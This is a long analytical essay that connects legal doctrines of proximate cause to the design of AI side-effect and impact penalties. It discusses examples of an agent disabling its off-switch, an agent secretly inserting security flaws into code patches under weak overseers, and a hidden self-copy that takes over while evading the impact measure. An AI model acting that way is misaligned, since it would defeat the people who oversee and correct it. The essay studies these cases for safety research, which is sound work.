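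*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) introduces the debate with *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), in which a New York court applied Beale's test. In December 1924, Markowitz sold an air rifle to thirteen-year-old Richard Kevans, although state law prohibited sales to anyone under sixteen. Richard's mother told Markowitz to take the rifle back. He refused, so she hid it, meaning to return it to her son when he was older. Six months later Richard found it and took turns with a friend shooting at a paper target on a cellar door. A shot went through a hole behind the target and blinded a seven-year-old boy, Charles Henningsen, in one eye.

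The court held Markowitz liable for $23,000. It reasoned that his force had never come to rest, because his wrongdoing "continued to be potentially active" while the rifle lay hidden.

Beale had considered almost the same situation and reached the opposite result. He wrote that if someone wrongly lets an explosive out of his control and it reaches an adult, the danger from his act is over, and he is not the proximate cause of anything a child later does with it. Richard's mother was an adult and had the rifle for six months, so by Beale's reasoning Markowitz should have won.

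Courts have disagreed in the same way. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) describes *Carter v. Towne* (1870), in which a child bought gunpowder. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was hurt. The court decided that the seller had not caused the injury, because the two women had been negligent.

The rifle and the gunpowder were lying still, so the disagreement was about "apparent safety". A hiding place appears safe if one expects a mother to choose it well and a boy not to search for it. Beale's test therefore depends on what people may expect of each other, although he phrased it in terms of forces.

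### Free acts, coincidences and fading

H.L.A. Hart and A.M. Honoré, two Oxford legal scholars, gave the descriptive view a better foundation in *Causation in the Law* (1959) by basing it on how people ordinarily talk about causes, in and out of court. They argued that a free and deliberate human act ends a causal chain. If a man drops a cigarette in some brambles and a stranger pours gasoline on the smoldering spot, most people would say that the stranger caused the fire. A coincidence or a very abnormal event also ends the chain. If a man knocks somebody down and a tree happens to fall on the victim at that moment, most people would say that the tree killed him.

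Psychologists have found some support for the principle about free acts. Kominsky and colleagues review studies of causal chains in which participants considered the first person less of a cause when the second person acted voluntarily rather than involuntarily.

Negligence is harder for the theory to explain. A careless doctor acts freely, yet the driver who injured the patient usually remains liable despite the doctor's mistake. Hart and Honoré answered that a merely careless act is not voluntary in their sense, because the person does not intend the result. They then had to explain *Purchase v. Seelye* (1918). A railroad worker had a hernia on his right side, and a surgeon who mistook him for another patient operated on his left. The court excused the railroad from liability for the mistaken operation, although the surgeon had not intended any harm. Hart and Honoré classed his mistake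 as so abnormal that it broke the causal chain.

Knobe and Shapiro find both answers strained. The surgeon was awake, nobody coerced him, and serious mistakes are fairly common. The obvious difference is that the surgeon behaved much worse than the other doctor, but a purely descriptive theory cannot use that difference.

In *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Michael Moore treats causation as a real relation that comes in degrees and weakens as a chain gets longer, so no later event has to cut the chain. A remote cause is one whose contribution has become too small to matter. If each link passed on 80% of the contribution, for example, about 11% would remain after ten links. This explains why responsibility seems to fade gradually, and it needs no special rule about human beings. Moore wants causation to be a fact because he thinks people deserve more blame when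 their wrongdoing injures someone, so a judge has to know whether it did before deciding how much blame is fair.

But even if Moore could measure the 11%, a judge would still have to decide whether 11% is enough for liability, because knowing how causation weakens doesn't settle where liability should end.

Abrams (2023) argues in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* that critics have dismissed proximate cause too easily. He accepts their premise that every event has many causes, but denies that the causes therefore have no order from near to remote. On his account, proximity is relative but still objective. A town can likewise be near one city and far from another, and both distances are facts.

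### The realist case

Leon Green, the law professor who pointed out the conflict between Beale and *Henningsen*, thought judges asked about causes when they really wanted to know "whether the defendant should be held responsible". He accused courts of giving causation doctrine the same reverence "that young children give to Santa Claus". He thought the doctrine mainly helped judges who had already made up their minds but could not or would not explain why. *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, the standard American treatise on tort law, suggests that "responsible cause" would be a better name than "proximate cause".

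The best evidence that legal cutoffs express moral judgment comes from cases in which the chain of events stays the same and only somebody's guilt changes. Suppose a city leaves a dangerous excavation beside a street and somebody knocks a pedestrian into it. In two cases with much the same hole and fall, Illinois's highest court held a city liable in 1889, when the push was careless, while Indiana's excused a town in 1888, when the push was deliberate.

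Hart and Honoré could explain those two cases because a deliberate push is a free act, but the suicide cases are harder for them to explain. Courts usually do not hold a careless person liable for the death when someone he injured later takes his own life while sane. They have sometimes imposed liability when the original wrong was intentional, such as blackmail. The victim's choice is equally free in both situations, so the difference has to come from how wrong the first act was.

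Moore answers that the courts made a mistake. In deciding whether the defendant broke a duty, a judge has already considered how badly he behaved. Considering it again under causation would count it twice, and would imply that moral qualities help cause train wrecks. This position is consistent, but it makes Moore's theory an account of what judges should do rather than what they do.

Knobe and Shapiro raise a different objection to the realists. In many states, a wife could not sue her husband for negligence. A husband who drove drunk and ran over his wife was not legally responsible, so on the realist view judges should have said that his driving was not the proximate cause of her injuries. Knobe and Shapiro think no judge would say that. Realists could reply that judges use proximate cause as an excuse only in hard cases, and the immunity rule made this case easy. But judges could also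 limit liability by finding that the defendant owed no duty, so it is unclear why they would need a second excuse.

### Knobe and Shapiro's third view

Formalists think a judge first finds a cause and then decides who is liable. Realists think the judge decides who is liable and then announces a cause. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who runs experiments on how people think, and Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher, think both sides treated "moral judgment" as a single thing. They propose this order:

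judgment that an act was wrong → judgment of cause → judgment of liability

The first judgment concerns only the act. A person can think it wrong to sell an air rifle to a boy without yet having a view on who should pay for an injury. The argument is therefore not circular, because it starts with one judgment and ends with a different one.

They answer Moore by separating the question of which events an outcome depended on from the question of which of those events people pick out as *the* cause. Somebody's good mood today depends on the sunshine, the oxygen in the air and the big bang, but people pick the sunshine. Someone can believe that wrongness affects which event people pick without believing that it helps cause train wrecks.

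Knobe and Shapiro think that people identify events as causes when they depart from what is normal, where "normal" combines what usually happens with what ought to happen. For example, when experimenters asked participants how much television it is normal to watch in a day, their answers fell between the amounts they considered average and ideal.

The formal model, which Thomas Icard and colleagues developed, gives each event C a score for how much of a cause people will consider it:

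score = (1 − c) × N + c × S

Here c is the normality of C, between 0 and 1. When C is abnormal, people tend to imagine the world without it and ask whether it was needed, whereas when C is normal they tend to imagine it still happening and ask whether it was enough. N is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without C, and 0 otherwise. S is how reliably C would still have led to the outcome if other things had gone a little differently.

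In *Henningsen*, the sale and the mother's failure to keep the rifle from her son were both necessary for the injury, so N is 1 for each. Neither was sufficient without the other, so S for each equals the normality of the other. The numbers in the table are invented, and the normality of the illegal sale is 0.2 throughout.

| What the mother does | Normality of her act | Seller's score | Mother's score |
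|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a hiding place most parents would trust | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Hides the rifle carelessly | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gives it back and urges her son to shoot at a neighbor | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The seller does the same thing in every row, but his score falls as the mother's act gets worse. Because courts need a yes-or-no answer, Knobe and Shapiro add a rule that a later act ends the defendant's liability if it is more abnormal than the defendant's own act. Under this rule, the seller avoids liability only in the third row. They read the real case as matching the second row, in which the mother was about as careless as the seller, so he remained liable.

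The scores work differently when either of two events would have been sufficient alone. Suppose a careless fire with a normality of 0.1 merges with a natural fire with a normality of 0.9, and either would have burned the house. Neither fire was necessary, so N is 0 for both, and each was sufficient, so S is 1 for both. Each fire's score therefore equals its normality, and the careless fire scores lower than the natural one.

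### What the experiments found

In a 2008 study by Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who lets administrative assistants take pens from her desk but has repeatedly asked professors not to. One morning an assistant and a professor, who both usually take pens, each take one. Later she has none left to write down an important message. The problem would not have arisen if either had left theirs, but participants tended to say that the professor caused it and the assistant did not.

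Participants might have been blaming the professor and choosing their words to match. Kominsky and colleagues designed an experiment in which the outcome was nothing to blame anybody for. In the story, Sue plans to buy the left half of a pair of bookends. Her husband Bill gets the right half from a friend, honestly in one version and by stealing it in the other. The next day Sue buys hers, and the couple own the pair. Sixty people recruited online rated how far they agreed that Sue caused this, on a scale from 1 to 7.

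Participants rated Sue as less of a cause when Bill had stolen his bookend. Owning two bookends is harmless, so participants had no reason to protect Sue from blame. This result is hard to reconcile with a realist account in which people decide whom to blame and then name a cause. It also differs from what Hart and Honoré's principle about free acts would predict, because Bill acts freely whether or not he steals the bookend.

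In three more experiments, Kominsky and colleagues confirmed that the effect does not depend on a bad outcome. They found that it appears when the outcome needs both people's actions and disappears when either person's would have been enough. They also found that breaking a rule that has nothing to do with morality can have the same effect.

They explain the results much as the formal model does. If Bill could easily not have stolen the bookend, Sue's purchase could easily have failed to complete the pair, so it seems a less reliable cause. In *Carter v. Towne*, selling the gunpowder led to an injury only because the mother and aunt hid it badly, and people can readily imagine them hiding it well. Participants in earlier studies rated every one of several necessary causes fully responsible for an outcome, which counts against the simpler explanation that people divide a fixed amount of causation,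 so that giving Bill more leaves less for Sue.

The model also predicted a result nobody had yet observed. In an experiment by Icard and colleagues, a boss orders Suzy to arrive at 9 a.m. and orders Billy to stay away. Both come, and they set off a motion detector that either could have triggered alone. Participants rated Billy as *less* of a cause when he broke the order than when he had permission to come. A wish to blame rule-breakers would have raised his rating for breaking the order.

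Later studies found the same effect, but in an unpublished 2019 paper, Justin Sytsma found that it appeared only when participants were not asked about both possible causes. This limit matters for courts because a judge deciding a case about two fires has to consider both.

Psychologists also disagree about why wrongdoing affects these ratings. Mark Alicke and colleagues attribute the effect to a desire to blame, and Kominsky and colleagues accept that this desire sometimes distorts people's judgments. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think moral rules and frequency work through separate processes. If so, a single number for "normality" combines two things that people treat separately. Knobe and Shapiro expect the model to need serious revision.

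### Decisions that do not fit

Because a result about bookends does not show how judges decide cases, Knobe and Shapiro compared their model with the decisions in *Prosser and Keeton*. They chose a treatise that takes the realist side to avoid being accused of picking convenient cases. The model fits many of the patterns in those decisions. For example, a rescuer's intervention rarely ends the first wrongdoer's liability, because rescuing people is admirable. A nurse who knowingly gives a patient an excessive dose of morphine does end it, because her act is much worse than the carelessness that put the patient in the hospital.

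Other cases provide little evidence for the model because it can accommodate either decision. In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1898), a railroad's careless fire merged with one of unknown origin, and the Wisconsin court excused the railroad. The model can account for this result because it gives the careless fire a lower score than an innocent one. But most American courts would hold the railroad liable. Knobe and Shapiro explain both results by saying that "supersede" can mean either outscoring another cause or lowering its score. The innocent fire only outscores the careless one, and courts may disagree about whether that is enough.

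The view that a worse act by someone else relieves the defendant of liability gives the wrong answer when the defendant's job was to prevent that act. In *Wallinga v. Johnson* (1964), a hotel left its safe unlocked and burglars took a guest's jewelry. Burglary is worse than forgetting to lock a safe, so on this view the hotel should have escaped liability, but the court held it liable. Knobe and Shapiro suggest that people who think about a duty to lock up valuables naturally imagine theft, so they don't see theft as abnormal in such cases. Nobody had tested this explanation when they wrote.

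The model errs in the opposite direction in *Goneau v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1922). A coupling between two train cars was defective, and a brakeman who went to repair it fell and hurt himself. Falling is less abnormal than neglecting a coupling, so the model makes the railroad liable. The court excused the railroad, reasoning that otherwise it would have to insure the brakeman against everything that happened until the train moved again. Knobe and Shapiro treat such coincidence cases as rare exceptions that judges make for policy reasons, like New York's old fire rule.

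The harm-within-the-risk test from section 29 of the Third Restatement gets both cases right without exceptions. Hotels should lock safes because of burglars, but railroads maintain couplings for reasons unrelated to a brakeman's footing. The tort scholar Anthony Sebok made this point in a 2021 Jotwell review of the article, using a case much like that of Richard and Kim. Children often drop things, so the model would not treat the child dropping the gun as abnormal, and the adult who handed it over would remain liable for the broken toe. Sebok thinks a judge should compare the defendant's wrong with the resulting harm, not with the events in between.

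Sebok also thinks that Knobe and Shapiro concentrated on a shrinking part of the law. Cases about later wrongdoers have become less important since juries began dividing damages among everyone at fault. But he agrees that the limit includes a moral judgment. Section 29 openly makes liability depend on what made the conduct wrong, so in his view tort lawyers already had a middle position between Beale and Green.

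### Whether the decisions are predictable

Realists often cite the disorder in the cases as evidence that judges decide by something other than the doctrine. Grady (2002), in *Proximate Cause Decoded*, denies that there is much disorder and claims that lawyers "can reliably predict" the results once they sort the cases into the right categories. If so, a computer program might learn to predict them too.

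Grady thinks courts require the plaintiff to pass two tests. The first is whether somebody else committed a wrong between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. If nobody did, the defendant can be liable even if the chain of events is very strange. In *Bunting v. Hogsett* (1891), the careless driver of a small mine locomotive saw a passenger train too late, put his engine in reverse and jumped off. The collision hurt nobody, but it knocked the throttle open. The empty engine ran backward around a loop of track and hit the stopped train again, injuring passengers. The court held the engine's owner liable for this extremely improbable sequence, in which nobody else had done anything wrong.

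The second test is whether, looking back, the precaution the defendant neglected would generally help prevent that sort of accident. Keeping a lookout helps prevent train collisions, so the passengers in *Bunting* passed this test too.

Each test has five categories. One covers anyone who tempts people the threat of damages cannot deter, such as children, criminals and anonymous crowds. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first teenagers to reach a traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court held the station liable even though the teenagers had driven recklessly.

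Grady uses two shipping cases to show that these categories explain more than probability does. In *The City of Lincoln* (1889), a steamer carelessly hit a sailing ship, which lost its compass and the instrument for measuring distance. Its crew mistook one lightship for another and ran aground, and the steamer's owners had to pay for the lost ship. In *Sinram v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1932), a tug carelessly hit a barge. The man in charge of the barge loaded it with coal without checking for damage, and it sank. The court held that the tug's owner did not have to pay for the lost coal. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that such neglect was unlikely, but Grady doubts that it was any less likely than a ship losing its compass. He thinks *Sinram* differed because the man on the barge knew about the collision and recklessly failed to look.

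Predictability would count against Green's suggestion that judges use proximate cause as a wild card, but it would not show that the limit describes causation, because a moral judgment that most judges share is also predictable. Grady's own categories contain such judgments, since sorting an accident requires deciding whether the later person committed a wrong and how serious it was. A program could learn the sorting from examples in which lawyers had already made those decisions. If it learned from judges' opinions instead, its training data would describe the facts as judges told them after reaching a result, so it might do worse on an accident that no judge had yet described.

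Decided cases also cannot show how often Grady's categories would have failed to predict the outcomes. The categories have also changed over time. By his account, one that once excused defendants now makes them liable, and two others are mainly historical. In his later article criticizing Shavell, Grady still claims that requiring both tests predicts decisions better than Shavell's theory does.

Grady admits that some cases fall between categories. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver left the road and hit a phone booth. The man inside saw the car coming but could not get out because the door had jammed. California's Supreme Court let him sue the phone company, which outraged many people who thought the driver alone was to blame. Grady considers the case close, because drunk driving is worse than an ordinary lapse, yet the company did nothing to encourage the driver. Under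 Knobe and Shapiro's model, the company would probably be excused, since drunk driving is worse than neglecting a door.

*Henningsen* is just as hard to classify. Markowitz supplied a rifle to a child, so he would remain liable under Grady's category for tempting people who cannot be deterred. But the mother knew about the danger and had a duty to deal with it. Grady has another category for people who ignore an obvious risk that someone else created, and under it the first wrongdoer is not liable. Choosing between the two categories requires judging how badly the mother behaved when she hid the rifle instead of getting rid of it.

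## Whether an impact measure's cutoff can avoid value judgments

Judges can rely on moral judgment when they decide how far liability reaches, but designers wanted an impact penalty that would work without it. A designer who says that a cutoff involves no value judgments could be making any of three claims:

- Application: a computer can apply the cutoff without information about which outcomes people care about.
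- Placement: the designer can justify where the cutoff lies without that information.
- Match: the cutoff separates side effects from other consequences roughly as people would, without that information.

A rule can be easy to apply without being justified or matching people's idea of a side effect. For example, a penalty that counts only changes to blue objects is easy to apply, but nobody could justify it, and it would match that idea only by accident.

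### Testing the earlier cutoffs

| Cutoff | Application | Placement | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Yes | Partly, from how far ahead the system predicts well | No, it omits slow poisons |
| Probability threshold | Yes, once somebody chooses the variables | Partly, from the size of prediction errors | No, it omits small risks to many people |
| Harm within the risk | Only if somebody supplies the reason for the prohibition | No | Fairly well |
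| User's authorization | Yes, once somebody lists the permitted changes | No, it depends on what the user wants | Fairly well for direct changes, but not for later ones |
| Other people's free acts | Yes, if the system can recognize a choice | No | No, it exempts deliberate persuasion |
| The agent's own project | Yes, once somebody fixes the project's boundaries | No | No, it omits preventable harm by others |
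| Usefulness to the decision | Yes, given a distance measure | Yes | Only as well as the distance measure does |

Most of these rules satisfy the application claim only because a person has already made the value judgment, by supplying a list, a boundary or a set of variables before the program runs.

A designer can defend some cutoffs with facts about the system. A cutoff can exclude effects that the system can only guess at, because guesses give it little basis for choosing, and effects that are the same under every option, because they cannot change which option is best. But a designer who sets the cutoff where the system's predictions become unreliable, instead of paying to improve them, has decided that the harms beyond it are not worth the expense.

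No rule in the table achieves a match without value information. If Knobe and Shapiro are right that people's sense of what is normal affects which events they call causes, the results of a rule that ignores norms will sometimes differ from people's judgments about what the system caused.

### Turner's requirements

In 2018 Turner published sixteen requirements for an impact measure that would be safe with arbitrarily powerful systems. The measure should work for any task, in any environment and under any way of representing the world, so that people and aliens would agree about what counts as a large impact. It should penalize plans that would do great damage if someone switched the system off midway, such as juggling bombs. It should also avoid clinginess and scapegoating.

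Turner gave two reasons for requiring a value-agnostic measure. Impact measures are most useful if designers fail to teach a system human values, and a measure that depended on that teaching would fail too. A reliable measure of *bad* change would also make the rest of the research unnecessary, because a system that minimized bad change would already have the right values.

He did not claim that such a measure would match people's idea of a side effect. He thought it very unlikely that any robust, value-agnostic method could pick out individual "effects" in every environment. His work on clinginess had also suggested to him that any penalty on the state of the world requires a trade-off that depends on values. He has since said that he no longer endorses grading measures by this list, but the list explains why his own measure does not trace effects.

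### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note in *Conservative Agency* that designers often give a system the wrong goal and correct it later. The correction is useless if the system has already broken the equipment that the right goal requires. The paper therefore proposes penalizing a system for changing its ability to pursue other, "auxiliary" goals.

Let Qᵢ(a) be the most reward the system could expect to collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The calculation has three steps:

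penalty(a) = sum over all auxiliary goals of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

scale = sum over all auxiliary goals of Qᵢ(do nothing)

score(a) = task reward − λ × penalty(a) ÷ scale

Suppose a cleaning robot is due to switch off at the end of its shift. Its auxiliary goals are polishing a vase, standing in the far corner and staying switched on. In the table, each plan is a single action and λ is 0.5, so the scale is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20.

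| Plan | Polish vase | Stand in corner | Stay on | Task reward | Score | Score if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk around the vase | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Disable the off-switch and keep working | 20 | 16 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.50 |

A side-effect penalty can lead a robot to walk around a vase instead of breaking it. But if the penalty counted only losses in what the robot can achieve, as relative reachability does, the robot would disable its off-switch, because staying on makes every other goal easier. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses so that people can still switch the system off and correct it.

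The measure penalizes breaking the vase because one of the goals requires the vase. The calculation does not trace later harms, such as someone cutting a foot on the broken glass. The measure still has a cutoff, since an effect that changes none of the Q-values carries no penalty, but the designer never has to say where in a causal chain to stop.

### The experiments with random goals

Turner and colleagues tested the measure in five small grid simulations, each with one side effect that a robot could cause. The robot could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. The robot earned 1 point for the task, and the researchers subtracted 2 from its performance if it caused the side effect, but they did not show the robot that deduction.

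Each auxiliary goal gave every possible state of the grid a random value between 0 and 1, and none of the goals referred to crates or people. With 30 of these goals, an agent that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world avoided the side effect in all five simulations. An agent that learned by trial and error, without a model, passed every test except the off-switch. In the crate simulation, five random goals were enough to avoid the side effect.

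The proposed explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A robot that wedges a crate into a corner becomes less able to achieve almost any goal that depends on where the crate is. If goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

The random goals do not explain the whole result. The robot disabled its off-switch when the researchers counted only losses. It put the vase back on the belt with an inaction baseline and blocked the pallet with a starting-state baseline. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains, so the improvement came mostly from those two choices.

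The grids also made random goals unusually informative. A state of the crate simulation consists of little more than the positions of the robot and the crate, so nearly every random goal depends on the crate. The simulation's designers had already left out details such as the scratches on the floor and the temperature of the room.

In a more detailed world, few random goals would involve any particular thing that people value. Suppose a system has 1,000 auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and only two of them need clean groundwater. A plan that poisons the groundwater reduces those two to zero, so the penalty is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.002. If this reckless plan is worth 1 point and λ = 0.5, it scores 0.999 and beats a careful plan worth 0.9. If 400 of the goals needed clean water, the penalty would be 0.4, the reckless plan would score 0.8, and the careful plan would win.

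*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) changed how designers choose the goals. It applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which colored cells live, die and spread, so one disturbance can cause chaos later. Learning to pursue random goals there would have taken far too much experience, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal, generated by a neural network trained to compress what the system observed while exploring at random. Nobody chose this goal by hand, so the method remained value-agnostic in its application, but what the goal covered depended on what the system could observe.

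*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gave the method a theoretical basis. It describes a system that learns its true objective only after a delay. Until then, the system should preserve its ability to complete "a wide range of plausible true objectives". Judging which objectives are plausible takes information about what people want, though much less than a full list of harms would require. For example, a designer uses such information in deciding that clean water is a more plausible objective than an arbitrary arrangement of atoms.

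In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes the method as a way to reduce a system's impact and says he has no approach that reliably stops AI systems from seeking power.

### Shah's objection

In 2018, Rohin Shah responded to Turner's list by adding the requirement that the measure alone should rule out every scenario in which humanity dies out, while still allowing most of what people already use AI for. He doubted that any value-agnostic measure could do both. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, would have been a catastrophe. A measure with no information about values must either permit AlphaGo in both that world and ours or forbid it in both.

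Shah concluded that a measure of impact either depends on values, fails to prevent some catastrophe, or stops the system from doing anything useful. He illustrated the last possibility with a system whose reward can never exceed 1 and that receives a penalty of 2 for every action except doing nothing. This system never acts, even though the penalty meets almost all of Turner's requirements.

Turner replied that a low-impact system could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, for example by switching it off. Real catastrophes, unlike a lost game, destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals. A single defeat would be a catastrophe only if people had a goal that one loss ruined forever, and he thought human goals were "simply not of this form". Shah accepted that his example was extreme.

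Another commenter suggested that some people do have such a goal, which is never to cause an instance of extreme suffering. Turner answered that the measure is meant to keep bad things recoverable, not to prevent all of them. He likewise said that breaking an easily replaced vase has only a slight impact, though enough to make the system walk around it when the task doesn't require breaking it. Most people would still call the broken vase a side effect.

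Shah's argument shows that no value-agnostic measure can suit every possible set of values, but it leaves open whether one can suit the values people actually have. Turner's defense, however, depends on a claim about the form of human goals. If that claim is true, a computer can apply the measure without any information about people, but the designer needs some to justify using it. The designer doesn't need much, since "people want to keep their options open" is far shorter than a list of everything people want.

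Turner asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. One reply described a system that creates a hidden copy of itself, which takes over the universe while keeping every quantity in the impact measure unchanged. Turner answered that releasing the copy would change the resources available to the original, and so its ability to pursue other goals. Measuring that ability is an advantage over comparing lists of variables.

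Another commenter expected AI systems to make the world change faster, so that people gradually lose control of it over months or years. No single action in that scenario need have an unusual impact. Turner thought that a limit on each system would still slow the process, provided that the combined impact of several systems never exceeded the sum of their separate limits. A designer would also have to prove that this condition holds.

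### Vaniver's objection and the design choices

A writer who uses the name Vaniver doubted that designers could solve the problem of impact separately from that of values. Splitting a problem in two helps only if the halves are independent. A penalty on side effects discourages good ones as well as bad ones, and it is hard to specify how a side effect differs from any other consequence further along the causal chain.

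A designer could stop trying to separate the two and just penalize impact. Vaniver thought this would work only if the designer got both the penalty and the task reward right. If the reward for some outcome is ten times what it should be, the system will accept a large, correctly estimated penalty to obtain a benefit the designer has overestimated.

Vaniver still considered the research worthwhile because it might offer another way to teach values. Instead of asking people which of two situations is better, a designer could ask how different they are. Relative reachability had made clear to Vaniver how much values must shape the description of states before a statistic about those states means anything, as the grids with crates illustrate.

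Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining each part of the penalty formula. For tasks such as highway driving, experts may have to write a baseline policy they know is safe. The distance measure has to distinguish helpful change from harmful change. If a system found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its task, an ordinary penalty would discourage the system from using it. Attainable utility preservation could reflect this difference through its auxiliary goals. But designers would then have to choose goals that represent people's values well enough in every situation, and they could get those goals wrong as easily as the original reward.

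Choosing the weight λ also involves value judgments. Turner and colleagues say it loosely expresses how misspecified the designer thinks the task reward might be. A designer can form that belief only by comparing the reward with what people want.

### Corrigibility proofs

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the measure as one part of a design for a corrigible system, which lets people switch it off or change it. The system adds up five weighted terms, from highest to lowest priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. Each weight is large enough that a lower term cannot outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task reward can vary by 20 points, and any action with a significant impact loses at least 0.5 on the impact term. The impact term then needs more than 40 times the weight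 of the task reward, because 0.5 × 40 = 20.

The impact term averages how much an action changes the expected value of each auxiliary goal, based on the system's beliefs instead of the true state of the world. If the system is certain that its off-switch works, and an action would lower the probability it assigns to this to 0.4, the goal "the switch works" contributes a change of 0.6. The one-round version assumes that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was. In a world that changes by itself, that assumption would bring back the problem of the sushi on the conveyor belt.

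The proofs hold for any auxiliary goals that differ enough from the other terms, so to that extent the design is value-agnostic. But the designer chooses the order of the terms, which expresses a view about what matters most. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a system can obey every command and still leave people worse off, or help them while resisting correction.

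To prove that the system benefits people, Nayebi assumes an overseer who switches it off whenever the action looks worse than a shutdown, given what the overseer has seen. The overseer therefore supplies the value judgments. If a plan will contaminate a well, the proof helps the people who drink from it only if the overseer knows about the contamination and objects.

Nayebi also lists practical limits. Existing estimates of impact and honesty work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) but would need richer data for agents that work for hours. Designers still set the gaps between the weights by hand.

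### A target rate instead of a fixed weight

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati remove the need to choose λ. They replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models or simple programs, and compare each action's scores with those of a safe baseline action. After every step, λ changes by

η × (loss − α)

where the loss is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one violation raises λ by 0.285 and each safe step lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe steps to cancel one violation, which amounts to one violation in 20 steps, or 5%.

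The test of the method used 300 software problems. An AI agent wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten weaker models scored each patch, and each model saw only four random files from the project. The least thorough patch was the baseline.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches used | Problems solved |
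|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets but gave up a considerable amount of useful work. Part of this loss may come from the formula, which penalizes any difference from the baseline in the overseers' scores, whether up or down. If ten overseers all give the baseline 0.6 and a better patch 0.9, the patch's penalty is 3, the same as if they had all given it 0.3.

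The designer no longer has to guess λ, but has to decide what counts as a violation, which action is safe, what the overseers should look for and how many violations are acceptable. In a second test, on text-based adventure games, the violations came from a list of 13 kinds of unethical act, such as deception and stealing, and the baseline was the option with the fewest violations. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the baseline in work on side effects is usually a reference point for measuring change, not a standard for judging performance. Overman and Bayati need it to be both, because their guarantee assumes the baseline never causes a violation.

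A target rate also permits harm up to that rate. In a simulation where a robot crosses fields of animals, the method did less harm than a fixed λ in summer, when animals were plentiful (61 against 88). In winter, when there were few, it did more (55 against 19), because λ fell and the robot explored more widely. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, but someone who cared about each animal might prefer the fixed λ.

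The guarantee covers delayed harms only if somebody eventually observes them. If violations take up to 1,000 steps to be observed, about 100,000 steps must pass before the delay adds less than one percentage point to the guaranteed rate. The method counts a poisoning that nobody ever traces to the system as a safe action and lowers λ. Overman and Bayati also say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which were the original reason for wanting an impact measure.

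### Learning the line from people

If the cutoff requires value judgments, a designer can try to have the system learn people's values instead of writing them down. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others in which a system infers what people care about from the current state of the world. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been walking around it. The inference works for things that people had to protect, but the system can learn little from a clean well if nobody nearby has ever owned a poison that could reach it. Turner and colleagues add that the method assumes the correct reward is a weighted sum of features of the world, an assumption their own method does not make.

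Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh instead let the system ask an overseer which features of the world it may change, choosing the most informative questions. This works when somebody can list the features, but it loses the protection Turner wanted, because a system that misunderstands the answers will misjudge its side effects in the same way.

### Asking operators

Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a large penalty as a signal that the system should ask the designer for feedback, so that the penalty alone no longer determines whether an action is blocked. Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 planned actions score above some threshold, and 10 of those 100 are harmful. A penalty that blocks all 100 stops 90 harmless actions. If the system asks instead, the designer has to answer 100 questions, but the 90 harmless actions go ahead if she judges them correctly.

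The threshold above which an AI asks its operator about an action is easier to justify than a cutoff in a penalty. An operator who can answer 20 questions a day can set the threshold so that about 20 actions a day exceed it. That choice depends on her time, so she doesn't have to decide which consequences matter. The measure also doesn't have to match her idea of a side effect, because she judges that herself when she reads each question.

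The measure still determines which effects she is asked about. If it saturates, every action gets the same score and her 20 questions are chosen at random. If it gives a poisoned well a penalty of 0.002, the poison may never reach the top 20. Asking her requires less of the measure than penalizing does, because the poison only has to rank among the day's largest effects, while a penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the reward for the task.

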